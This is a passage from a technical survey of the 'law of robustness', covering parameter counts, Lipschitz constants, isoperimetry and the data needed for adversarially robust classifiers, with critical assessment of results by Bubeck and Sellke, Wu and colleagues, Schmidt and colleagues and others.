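The requirement of about nd parameters cannot be much improved, because a simple function achieves it. Draw n points from the unit sphere, where n is at most polynomial in d. In high dimensions, random points are nearly at right angles to one another, so with high probability every pair is at least 1 apart. Put a cone of radius ½ on each point, with its tip at the height of the label:

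f(x) = Σ yᵢ · max(0, 1 − 2‖x − xᵢ‖).

The cones do not overlap, so f fits every label exactly, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2. Each of the n examples has d coordinates and one label, so describing f takes n(d + 1) numbers. Bubeck and Sellke use a similar function with smooth bumps.

The construction also covers smaller models. It projects the inputs onto a fixed subspace with p/n dimensions and builds the same function there. The projection multiplies distances by about √(p/(nd)), so the Lipschitz constant rises to order √(nd/p), matching the law. With d = 784 and 100 parameters per example, it rises by a factor of 2.8. The argument works if the subspace has at least on the order of log n dimensions, which keeps the projected points apart.

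This function is a lookup table. A new point on the sphere is typically about 1.4 away from every training point, so it lies outside all the cones and the function predicts zero.

Any function with a small L has a related problem on a single isoperimetric distribution, because isoperimetry makes it nearly constant on new inputs. Suppose the correct label is the sign of the first coordinate, in 1,000 dimensions. That coordinate is typically about ±0.03, so a function needs a slope of around √d, or 32, to give outputs near ±1. The law requires about nd parameters when L has to be near 1, but no function that smooth can produce those outputs. If L can be as large as √d, the law requires only about n parameters.

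Mixtures avoid the problem because, if each class of images is a separate cluster, a function with L near 1 can have a different average on each cluster. It can then predict each cluster's usual label and also memorise the exceptions. Memorising the exceptions requires nd parameters. The law's relevance to real data therefore depends on whether the data resemble a modest number of such clusters.

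### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues (2018), who trained networks of different sizes on MNIST to resist adversarial attack. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each. Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 × 10⁶.

The product nd is 4.7 × 10⁷ if d is the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke instead assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, since images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The law then predicts a minimum of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. This is closer to the observed range than the figure on the order of 10⁴ that they give for the classical rule of one parameter per example. But the jump in accuracy occurred at a fifth of the low end of that prediction, so the estimate is not a strict lower bound.

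For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke use 1.4 × 10⁷ images of about 2 × 10⁵ coordinates and assume that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than that. This gives a minimum of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The networks trained for robustness on ImageNet by 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed because the networks were too small. This conclusion depends on the effective dimension. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would put nd at 5.6 × 10⁸, within the range of the existing networks.

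Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative" for several reasons. The noise level of an image dataset is unknown, so they tentatively use the error rate of good ordinary models, which is a couple of per cent on MNIST. The experiments measured robust accuracy on test images, while the law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant L. To connect the two, Bubeck and Sellke assume that high robust accuracy implies both a low training error and a small L, although, as noted earlier, a model with a large global L can also have high robust accuracy. The attacks also limited how much any pixel could change, while the law uses Euclidean distance.

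The estimates also leave out the constants. With the 10⁴ from the proof, c = 1 and d = 784, the theorem rules out L = 1 on MNIST only when p times its logarithmic factor is below about 4,700 · ε². The true constants may be much more favourable, but the theorem as proved does not establish a minimum of a million parameters.

Training can also avoid the law by stopping once the training error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) in which early stopping helped adversarial training. Having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied two simplified models of neural networks and found that enough parameters gave a smooth fit in the model where training changes the weights only slightly, but not in the one where the first layer keeps its random initial weights.

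### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about the simpler case of networks with one hidden layer. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network with m neurons that fits random ±1 labels on n random points has L of at least order √(n/m), however large its weights are. This matches √(nd/p), because each neuron has about d weights and so p is about md. Keeping L near 1 would take about one neuron per example, while about n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels if L can be large.

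The universal law proves this for weights of at most polynomial size. The three-layer network with one enormous parameter shows that such a limit is necessary at depth three, which left open whether two-layer networks need it. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, a preprint from July 2026, proves that ReLU networks do not, at the cost of a logarithm. For inputs from a sphere in at least three dimensions, or from a Gaussian whose dimension is at least of order log n, every ReLU network that fits ε below the noise level has

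L ≥ C₁ · ε · √( n / ((m + 1) · log(C₂(m + 1)nd/ε)) ),

where C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. The theorem also covers other activation functions made of straight pieces.

With unlimited weights, no finite grid of parameter settings covers the class, so the proof uses a grid of functions. A ReLU neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and the size of the bend is the neuron's coefficient. Two neurons with coefficients 1,000 and −999 that bend the function along the same hyperplane in the same way can be merged into one neuron with coefficient 1. After all such mergers, every remaining hyperplane has points that lie on none of the others, so no other neuron can cancel the bend there. The slope of an L-Lipschitz function stays between −L and L, so each coefficient is at most 2L in absolute value. On a sphere, the limit also depends on the hyperplane's distance from the centre. Any smooth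 network can therefore be rewritten with moderate weights, even if its actual weights are huge.

This argument fails for smooth activation functions. Two neurons with coefficients 1/η and −1/η and slightly shifted inputs approximate the derivative of the activation function. As η shrinks, the coefficients grow without limit, but the neurons' combined output can remain smooth, with no sharp bend to measure.

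The logarithm noticeably lowers the bound at realistic sizes. With 60,000 examples, 784 dimensions and 600 neurons, √(n/m) is 10. If ε and the unknown constants are all 1, the logarithm is about 24 and reduces the bound from 10 to about 2. Shmalo removes n from the logarithm when n is large enough compared with md², but whether any logarithm is needed remains open. For arbitrary Lipschitz activations, he proves the conjectured rate for exact fits by a single neuron when n is large enough compared with d. Much of the high-dimensional case is still open for two or more neurons.

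Shmalo also shows that the law is nearly tight at one neuron per example. When the inputs are nearly at right angles, a ReLU network with 2n neurons fits all n labels with L below 5. Each pair of neurons makes a ramp that rises only near one example, much like the cones above. It is unknown whether two-layer networks with far fewer than n neurons can achieve √(n/m).

### Other losses and classifiers

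The original law uses squared error. Bubeck and Sellke extend it to any bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the prediction by treating the law as a bound on the gap between training and test error. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) prove a version for Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and relative entropy (which is closely related to cross-entropy).

Classifiers need a different measure of smoothness, because rescaling their scores changes L without changing any decision. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label, which they call class stability and write as S. Their theorem covers a finite set of classifiers on isoperimetric data. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, with p at least n, and suppose that even the best classifier in the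 set makes errors on a fraction R* of new inputs. Under mild conditions on the input space and decision regions, with high probability every classifier whose training error is at most R* − ε has

S < max{ (3K/ε) · √(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) · log(6K/ε)) },

where K is a fixed constant. When p is close to n, S can be at most of order 1/√d. Reaching an S of order 1 takes p of order nd, as in the original law.

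Networks have infinitely many parameter settings, and a small change in the parameters can flip every label. For example, with scores w · tanh(x), moving w from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses the classifier everywhere except at zero. Von Berg and colleagues therefore prove their law for networks using the average size of the score divided by L. This quantity never exceeds S, and it is an average version of the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant that determines a certified distance.

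Isoperimetry alone limits S on a single distribution. The signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is 1-Lipschitz, so it stays close to its average. If each label covers at least a tenth of inputs, that average must be close to zero, and the inequality above limits S to at most about 5√(c/d). For d = 784 and c = 1, this is 0.18, regardless of the number of parameters. S can be larger only if the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same label, or if the data has several clusters, a case to which von Berg and colleagues say their results extend.

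Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each, until accuracy on the training images reached at least 99%. They measured S by attacking each image with increasingly large perturbations until its label changed. Both S and the ratio of score to Lipschitz constant increased with width and then levelled off, following the same general pattern as test accuracy. The size of the weights did not follow this pattern. S also increased with width in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and in MNIST networks that have no finite Lipschitz constant because their neurons switch abruptly between two values.

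These results fit the law but are a weak test of it. The eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks had from about 1.2 million parameters at width 256 to 36 million at width 2,048 (the narrowest did not reach 99%). These counts all lie between n, which is 50,000, and nd, which is about 154 million. In that range the law's upper limit on S grows like √p, but S need not grow with it, and the limit does not explain why S levelled off. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that S levels off as networks approach the best available decision boundary. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%, so that boundary would have to be the best for this type of network. The attacks can also miss the nearest boundary, which would make S look larger than it is.

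Von Berg and colleagues also varied isoperimetry directly, by training networks on Gaussian data with increasing variance. At low variance, S increased with width and then levelled off. At high variance, it sometimes fell as width increased. They think this suggests that the benefit of size depends on isoperimetry, but say that confirming it would take more widths and harder datasets. However, increasing the variance only magnifies the data. Magnifying the data and any classifier together multiplies S and √c by the same factor, so the law is unaffected. The change in the curves must therefore come from how training responds to larger inputs.

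### What remains without isoperimetry

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry, so Wu and colleagues prove a bound for any distribution on a ball of radius 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits ε below the noise level has

L ≥ (ε/32) · √( n / (p · ln(36WJ/ε) + ln(2/δ)) ).

The proof follows the same steps as that of the universal law, with a weaker inequality in place of isoperimetry. The bound is of order √(n/p), smaller than the universal law's by a factor of √d. Wu and colleagues describe it as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for polynomial weights without isoperimetry. But in their statement of the conjecture p is the number of parameters, while in the original it is the number of neurons. A two-layer network with m neurons has about md parameters, so their bound is of order √(n/(md)), which is weaker than the original conjecture.

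They also conclude that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. A weaker lower bound only leaves this possibility open, and the universal law rules it out for isoperimetric data. Wu and colleagues mention that networks with 10⁶ parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, and that 10⁷ to 10⁸ are enough for ImageNet. These figures do not settle the question, because robustness near the training images does not imply a small global Lipschitz constant. Fewer parameters can be enough for some data. If the inputs lie in a subspace of about log n dimensions and remain well separated, the cone construction needs only about n log n parameters.

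An appendix by von Berg and colleagues explains why the method gives so little without isoperimetry. Any function with values between −1 and 1, however steep, satisfies

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2).

A Lipschitz bound helps the proof only if it gives a stronger inequality than this. For an arbitrary distribution on a space of diameter D, the standard inequality for Lipschitz functions is stronger only when L is below 2/D, or 1 for the unit ball. With isoperimetry, the inequality is stronger for every L up to √(d/c), or about 55 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates if c is 1. The argument can therefore show that L must be much larger than 1 only with isoperimetry.

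This can be made precise for the bound of Wu and colleagues by considering a finite class of N functions, where ln N takes the place of the expression under n. To fit ε below the noise level, a function must have an average product with the noise of at least ε/4, as in the proof above. For a single function, smooth or not, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to exp(−nε²/32). If ln N is well below nε²/32, then almost certainly no function in the class fits at all. If ln N is at least nε²/32, the lower bound on L is at most

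(ε/32) · √(32/ε²) = 1/√32 ≈ 0.18.

Moving from a finite class to a network changes the constants, but the lower bound on L stays below 1. Fitting labels of +1 and −1 exactly in the unit ball already requires L to be at least 1, since two examples with opposite labels are at most 2 apart. For a partial fit with ε = 0.06 and ln N = 0.01n, the bound requires L to be at least 0.019, which is not obvious in advance. But it never rules out a model with L = 1, whatever the values of n and p, so it cannot show that robustness requires a large model.

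*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) has the same problem. Husain and Balle prove that if a function from a given class fits random labels on a sphere with a squared error below about 0.26, its Lipschitz constant is at least 0.007 divided by the Rademacher complexity of the class. For two-layer networks with m neurons and bounded weights, this lower bound is of order √(n/m), and they present it as a solution to the conjecture in that case. For deep networks with bounded weights, they conclude that a small L requires about log n layers.

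But a class that can usually fit random labels this well has a high Rademacher complexity. A squared error below 0.26 means the average product of label and output is at least 1 − √0.26, or 0.49, so the complexity is about 0.49 or more. The lower bound on L is then at most about 0.015. Comparing the average outputs for the two labels gives a better bound without a theorem. These averages differ by at least 0.98, and no two inputs are more than 2 apart, so L is at least 0.49. When Husain and Balle's bound is large, networks in the class almost never fit the labels. Their result therefore shows that networks with bounded weights need about n neurons, or about log n layers, to memorise random labels, whether smoothly or not.

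The universal law passes this test if the dimension is high enough. With the constants in its proof, a finite class can fit with L = 1 only if ln N is at least ε²nd/(10⁴c), while fitting with no limit on L requires only that ln N be at least nε²/32. The first requirement is stricter when d/c is above about 312. A class with ln N between these two values may then be able to fit the noise, but not with L = 1. Better constants would lower the threshold on d/c, but the gap grows with d only because of isoperimetry.

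## Does more data help or hurt a smooth model?

Wu and colleagues prove that learning an arbitrary Lipschitz function can take exponentially many examples, as described above. They also prove, in Theorem 3.9, that a model of any size needs a larger Lipschitz constant to memorise the noise in a larger dataset, an effect they call the "curse of big data". The two theorems seem to disagree about whether more data helps, but they are compatible because a model can learn from noisy data without memorising the noise.

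Theorem 3.9 covers n independent examples with inputs in a unit ball and a noise level σ² above zero. As in the universal law, ε is the amount by which the training error falls below σ². The proof assumes at least three dimensions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits ε below the noise level has

L ≥ (n^(1/d) / K) · (ε/8 − ½√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)),

where K is at least 96. For large n the term with δ is negligible, which leaves a lower bound of εn^(1/d)/(8K). The number of parameters does not appear, so a larger model cannot avoid the bound.

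### How crowding leads to steep slopes

As the number of points n in a d-dimensional ball grows, the typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbour shrinks like n^(−1/d). If noise gives two neighbours opposite labels, +1 and −1, a function that fits both has to change by 2 over that distance.

The proof makes this precise with Rademacher complexity. As explained earlier, fitting ε below the noise level implies a gap of at least ε between training and test error. This gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. Squared loss changes at most four times as fast as the prediction, so the complexity of the losses is at most four times that of the L-Lipschitz functions. The complexity of those functions is at most KL/n^(1/d), the rate described earlier. Together, these bounds give ε ≤ 8KL/n^(1/d) plus the 1/√n term, and solving for L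 gives the theorem.

Wu and colleagues use well-spaced points to show that the exponent 1/d cannot be improved. A unit ball has room for n points at least n^(−1/d) apart, so a function with L = 2n^(1/d) can fit any labels of ±1 on them. They state this result for every distribution on the ball, but it cannot hold for all of them. In forty dimensions with ten million examples, the required spacing is 0.67, and a distribution on a line through the centre of the ball has room for only three points that far apart. When data vary in fewer directions, the points get closer together more quickly as n grows, so L has to grow faster too.

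Independent random points are also less evenly spaced than chosen ones. If they are uniform in the ball, the closest pair is typically at a distance of order n^(−2/d), so an exact fit needs L of order n^(2/d). L of order n^(1/d) is enough to get the error below the noise level, because the function can then ignore the few closest pairs.

This growth is slow at realistic sizes. In forty dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.5 for ten million examples and 1.8 for ten billion. With well-spaced points, a thousandfold increase in data therefore raises the L sufficient for an exact fit from about 3.0 to 3.6.

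The theorem guarantees far less than that. K is about 99 in forty dimensions, so a model that fits 0.06 below the noise level on ten million examples must have L of at least about 0.0001. This lower bound on L reaches 1 only beyond 10¹⁶⁴ examples. Better constants might greatly reduce that number, but as proved, the theorem places no meaningful limit on models trained on data of this dimension.

### Learning the signal without the noise

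Suppose every correct label is +1 and annotators flip one in ten. The best possible prediction is the constant function 0.8. Its training error is close to the noise level of 0.36 and its Lipschitz constant is zero, whether the dataset has ten thousand examples or ten billion. A function with a training error of 0.30 has to fit some of the flipped labels, and the flipped examples get closer together as the dataset grows. Theorem 3.9 applies to this function but not to the constant one.

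The same holds for any target. Let g(x) be the average label at input x. A model that has learned g has a training error near σ² and needs only the Lipschitz constant of g, which does not depend on n. So learning g may take exponentially many examples, but they do not make the function steeper.

Even a model that memorises noise need not become very steep at that sample size. At the threshold of 524,288 examples in ten dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 3.7. Wu and colleagues rule out a bounded L only when n grows faster than every fixed exponential in d, as dᵈ does.

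The inequality behind the "curse of big data" also bounds ε for a fixed L, since ε is at most 8KL/n^(1/d) plus the small term. As n grows, an L-Lipschitz model can fit less of the noise, so it overfits less and its training error becomes a better guide to its test error.

The proof requires only a gap between training and test error, so it also covers overfitting without label noise. A model with a training error of zero and a test error of 0.1 on perfectly labelled data must satisfy the same bound with ε = 0.1. Later extensions of the universal law keep the noise condition. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for models with several outputs, such as one score per class, and again assumes a training error of at most σ² − ε. With ten outputs, the guaranteed L is about a third as large as with one, although this reduction disappears if the noise does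 not depend on the input.

In *Some Intriguing Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, a version of their study introduced above, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a network with 256 hidden neurons until it fit its data, using 100 to 4,000 examples from MNIST1D, a small dataset with 40 coordinates per input. The steepest slope at any training example grew roughly like n^0.37, a factor of about 3.9 over the whole range. The theorem's n^(1/40) would grow by a factor of only 1.1. The average slope grew almost as fast as the steepest, so the increase does not come only from taking the maximum over more examples.

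This result agrees with the direction of the theorem but is weak evidence for a loss of robustness. The theorem gives only a minimum for L, so faster growth does not contradict it. The networks were trained with cross-entropy loss, which raises L throughout training, and the reported results don't show whether margins also grew. The experiment covers only one small network and four dataset sizes.

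Khromov and Singh's experiment with label noise is closer to the theorem's subject. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 after shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels. As they expected, slopes rose with noise while a network could still memorise it, then fell. They had expected the fall because the best prediction for labels that a network cannot memorise is close to constant. The turning point moved to larger networks as the noise increased. Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

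### Removing examples or padding inputs

When a dataset is large compared with its dimension, Wu and colleagues suggest either training on fewer examples or adding "special covariates" to the inputs to spread them over more dimensions.

Removing examples has little effect on the bound unless the dimension is small. In forty dimensions, reducing ten billion examples to ten million lowers n^(1/d) by only 16%, and halving n^(1/d) would mean keeping about one example in a trillion. Removing examples can also do serious harm, since the same paper shows that too few can make good predictions impossible. Stopping training when the error reaches the noise level, or choosing L by held-out error, addresses the cause without discarding data.

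The effect of padding depends on what the added coordinates contain. Adding zeros to raise the dimension from 40 to 4,000 lowers n^(1/d) for ten billion examples from 1.8 to 1.006, but it does not change the distances between the points. The original 40-dimensional bound still applies, so the function is no easier to fit smoothly.

Padding the input with coordinates computed from it does not help either. Once the padding rule is fixed, the padding and the model together are a function of the original input. If that function fits the noise, the original bound applies to it, and an attacker who changes the original input can exploit the same steepness, even though some of it now comes from the padding rule rather than the model.

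Adding random coordinates, drawn separately for each example, increases the distances between examples. The coordinates act as serial numbers, so a smooth model can memorise a wrong label under a number that is unlikely to occur again. This makes memorisation less harmful, but a model that never memorised the label would predict new inputs at least as well. Adding them is therefore useful only if something requires the model to fit the noise.

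### The universal law as a generalisation bound

Theorem 3.9 covers all L-Lipschitz functions, which is why its rate is so slow in high dimensions. A network with p parameters can represent only some of these functions. In the last part of *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke restate their law as a bound on the gap between training and test error for such a restricted class.

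They take a finite class of N functions with Lipschitz constant at most L and values between −1 and 1. The inputs come from a mixture of k distributions that satisfy isoperimetry with constant c. For any bounded loss that changes no faster than the prediction, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most a constant times the largest of

√(k/n),  L√(c · log N / (nd))  and  √(log(1/δ)/n)

for all functions in the class at once. A grid argument extends this to networks, with log N replaced by roughly p times a logarithm.

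The proof is the same as for the law, except that random signs replace the label noise. The first term comes from the function's average on each of the k clusters, and the second from its deviations from those averages. The law follows because a gap of ε is possible only if at least one of the three terms is of order ε or larger. When n is large compared with k/ε² and log(1/δ)/ε², it must be the term containing L.

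The ordinary bound for N functions is of order √(log N/n), so isoperimetry reduces the required number of examples by a factor of d/(cL²) as long as the other two terms are small. Suppose log N is a million, d = 1,000, c = 1, and we want a gap of at most 0.1. Ignoring constants, the ordinary bound requires 100 million examples. With L = 5, the new bound requires 2.5 million, provided there are at most 25,000 clusters. Halving L to 2.5 reduces the number to 625,000.

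A higher dimension slows learning for the full Lipschitz class, but it lowers the data requirement here because p and L are held fixed. In practice, networks for larger inputs often have more parameters.

The bound limits only the gap between the two errors, so both may still be high. In the earlier example where the label is the sign of the first coordinate, a useful function needs L of about √d. The saving factor d/L² is then about 1, so the smoothness bound is no better than the ordinary one. The saving is greatest when the labels depend mainly on the cluster.

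### The link to robust test error

Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". More and colleagues address it for squared loss. Their robust error is the largest loss within distance ρ of each input, averaged over inputs.

Their main lemma starts from the fact that moving an input by ρ changes an L-Lipschitz prediction by at most Lρ. Each prediction's distance from its label therefore grows by at most Lρ. Squaring and averaging over the training set gives

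robust training error ≤ (√(training error) + Lρ)².

The robust test error is at least the ordinary test error, which is at least σ². For a model that fits ε below the noise level, the gap between its robust errors is therefore at least

σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)².

This is positive when Lρ < σ − √(σ² − ε). In the annotator example, where σ² is 0.36 and the training error is 0.30, Lρ must be below about 0.052. With L = 1 and ρ = 0.02, the robust test error exceeds the robust training error by at least 0.038.

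This guaranteed gap is smaller than ε whenever Lρ is above zero. The proof leaves out any harm an attacker causes on test inputs, because it replaces the robust test error with σ². The lemma therefore shows that memorised noise also creates a gap in robust error, but not that robustness makes this gap larger than the ordinary one.

More and colleagues then combine the lemma with their result that robust loss has at most twice the Rademacher complexity of ordinary loss. They conclude that L still has to grow like n^(1/d) when they consider the whole class, which they call the global setting. For their local result, they include only functions whose squared robust loss averages at most r over the distribution. Leaving out constants, small terms and a factor that depends on d, they obtain

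L ≥ ε / (ρ√(σ² − ε) + Dn^(−1/d) + ρ√ε),

where D is the diameter of the input space. For a fixed ρ above zero, this bound stops growing once n^(−1/d) is small. The exact version levels off at (σ − √(σ² − ε))/ρ, the value of L at which the lemma stops giving a positive gap. In the annotator example with ρ = 0.01, that is about 5.2, however large n becomes.

The terms containing ρ come from the lemma, which is the same in the local and global settings, so the global argument of More and colleagues also gives a bound that levels off unless ρ shrinks as n grows. This counts against their suggestion that the radius matters locally because the global class contains so many functions that it hides the effect of perturbations. The restriction to small robust loss adds only a term of order √(r/n), which is smaller than n^(−1/d) in three or more dimensions. With noisy labels, r also cannot be below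 σ⁴, since the average robust loss is at least σ².

The functions in the local class also fit below the noise level, so Theorem 3.9 applies to them. Their Lipschitz constants must still grow like n^(1/d), whatever the radius. The local result is therefore a weaker lower bound, and it does not show that these functions can stay smoother.

The work helps with one direction of the open problem. The inequality for robust training error also holds for test error, so a model with low test error and a small Lρ has low robust test error. More and colleagues' method extends Bubeck and Sellke's generalisation bound to robust loss. Replacing each of the N functions by its highest and lowest values within distance ρ gives at most 2N L-Lipschitz functions, so the bound holds for the robust loss with a larger constant. On isoperimetric data, a smooth network's robust training error therefore reliably indicates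 its robust test error at about the same sample size as for ordinary error.

Bubeck and Sellke's comparison with MNIST depends on the converse, that low robust test error implies a small L. More and colleagues do not prove this, and their bounds contain no parameter count, so the bounds cannot establish that robust accuracy requires a large network. The implication is false for the global Lipschitz constant, as noted earlier, so a theorem of this kind would have to use slopes near the data. Bubeck and Sellke expect some version of their law to hold without label noise, but think proving it would require analyzing how training arrives at one function among those that fit the data.

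## How much more data does robust accuracy need than ordinary accuracy?

The theorems so far mostly constrain L. Other researchers have studied robust test error directly by counting the examples a learner needs before its predictions withstand attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) derived the ratio of about √d given earlier from a simple problem in which one example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

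### Two Gaussian clouds

Each label y in this problem is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg,

where θ is an unknown vector of length √d and g is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Here σ measures noise in the inputs, not in the labels. An attacker can change every coordinate by up to ρ.

A learner with one example (x₁, y₁) can estimate θ as w = y₁x₁ and classify a new input x by the sign of w·x. For a positive example, w·x averages d and varies by about σ²√d, because the noise in the two inputs partly cancels across the coordinates. The average exceeds the variation if σ is below a constant times d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error is then at most 1% with high probability. The sum over all coordinates is reliable even though each one carries very little information when d is large.

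The attacker can lower w·x by ρ times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. With one example, those coordinates are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 0.8σd. The reduction therefore exceeds the average value of w·x, which is d, once σ is above about 1.25/ρ. Averaging yᵢxᵢ over n examples reduces the noise in w by a factor of √n, so the classifier needs roughly ρ²σ² examples, which is of order ρ²√d when σ is of order d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough, up to a constant, for ρ between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

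The proof that no other method can do much better starts with θ drawn at random from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is m, the average of the products yᵢxᵢ multiplied by n/(σ² + n). Given the training data, new positive examples have a Gaussian distribution centred on m, and negative ones have the same distribution centred on −m. If no coordinate of m is larger than ρ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

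The coordinates of m have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest is about √(2 ln d) times that. When σ is of order d^(1/4), every method therefore has an expected robust error close to ½ unless n exceeds a constant times ρ²√d / log d.

The attacker in this proof needs only the training data, not the classifier. One perturbation per class works against every method. The same argument applies when the average of each class shifts by up to ρ per coordinate between training and testing.

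### The factor at image sizes

√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and about 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph (d = 150,528). These figures leave out ρ², the logarithm and the constants, which make a large difference.

The averaging method allows a more precise calculation. Suppose every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and set σ so that one example gives an ordinary error of 1%. This makes σ about 4.8 for the smaller image and 12.9 for the larger one. The robust error after n examples is then close to

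Φ̄( √d · (1 − ρa) / (σ√(1 + σ²/n)) ),

where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t, and a is the average of |1 + σg/√n| for such a variable g. The table compares the number of examples that brings this error down to 1% with the lower bound in its explicit form, ρ²σ²/(8 ln d).

| | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| √d | 55 | 388 |
| Examples for 1% ordinary error | 1 | 1 |
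| Examples for 1% robust error, ρ = ¼ | about 5 | about 14 |
| Examples for 1% robust error, ρ = ½ | about 14 | about 50 |
| Explicit lower bound, ρ = ¼ | 0.02 | 0.11 |

With one example and ρ = ¼, the robust error is about 49% in the first column and above 99.9% in the second. The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy is therefore large, but a few more examples close it. At this ρ, robust accuracy needs 5 or 14 times as much data as ordinary accuracy, rather than 55 or 388 times as much.

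The explicit lower bound is below one example at both sizes, and at ρ = ¼ it exceeds one only above about 26 million coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues get this bound by simplifying a somewhat stronger formula. At ρ = ½ and d = 150,528, that formula implies that any method given two examples has an expected robust error of at least about a quarter.

### Inputs that are nearly black and white

Robust accuracy on MNIST was already around 90% when Schmidt and colleagues wrote their paper, which seemed to conflict with a large data requirement. They explain this result with a second model, in which every coordinate of θ and of the input is +1 or −1. Each input coordinate matches the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability ½ + τ. For 784 pixels, their bound guarantees with high probability that one example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%, if each pixel matches at least about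 73% of the time (τ ≥ 0.23).

Linear classifiers need about as much extra data for robustness here as in the Gaussian model. When τ and ρ are both of order d^(−1/4), a linear classifier needs at least about √d / log d examples. If ρ is above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one-sixth, however much data it is trained on.

Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1, a simple nonlinear step, removes the need for extra data. It undoes any perturbation with ρ below 1, so the classifier learned from one example works as well as it does without an attacker. Rounding doesn't help with Gaussian data, because many coordinates lie so close to zero that a small change flips the rounded value. Two problems that need the same amount of data for ordinary accuracy can therefore need very different amounts for robust accuracy.

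### Experiments with fewer images

Schmidt and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They used adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack has perturbed to raise its current loss. The attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps to increase the loss while keeping each image within a given radius of the original. For each subset and test radius, they reported the best accuracy over several training radii and, on SVHN, two network sizes.

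On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

On MNIST, replacing the first layer with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy. With that layer, even ordinary training gave nearly the best robustness then known for ρ = 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to black or white. These results agree with the two models, but the experiments did not vary d, so they do not test the √d rate.

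Under attack, a larger network trained on all of CIFAR-10 classified nearly every training image correctly but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of unperturbed test images correctly. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The training procedure may also explain part of the gap, since early stopping helped in the experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter mentioned above and requires no new images.

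Real images could avoid the Gaussian bound in two ways. The noise may be much smaller than d^(1/4), or the learner may have prior information about θ, for example through its architecture. The lower bound applies to methods that must work for most values of θ.

### The best possible robust error

More data can reduce robust error only to the minimum that the distribution allows. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates this minimum for two equally common classes by pairing examples, one from each class. If an attacker can turn both examples in a pair into the same input, a classifier can get at most one of them right. The minimum robust error is half the largest share of examples that can be paired this way.

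For two Gaussian clouds, the best attack moves each class by a fixed vector towards the other, and a linear classifier is optimal. When the noise is equal in all coordinates and the attacker can change each by up to ρ, shrinking each coordinate of θ towards zero by ρ gives the optimal weights. Coordinates smaller than ρ get zero weight because the attacker can cancel them. In the CIFAR-sized example above with ρ = ¼, the minimum robust error is below 10⁻¹⁷, so an almost perfect robust classifier exists, but one example is too little data to find it.

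Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the minimum error for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The gap between this minimum and the error of robustly trained networks grew with the radius, most clearly on CIFAR-10. But a finite set of images contains fewer confusable pairs than the full distribution, so the true minimum may be higher than the computed one.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, prove how fast robust error approaches its minimum. Let r be the distance between the two class averages after the best attack, in units of the noise. The minimum robust error is Φ̄(r/2). The best achievable excess over that minimum is of order

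exp(−r²/8) · d/n,

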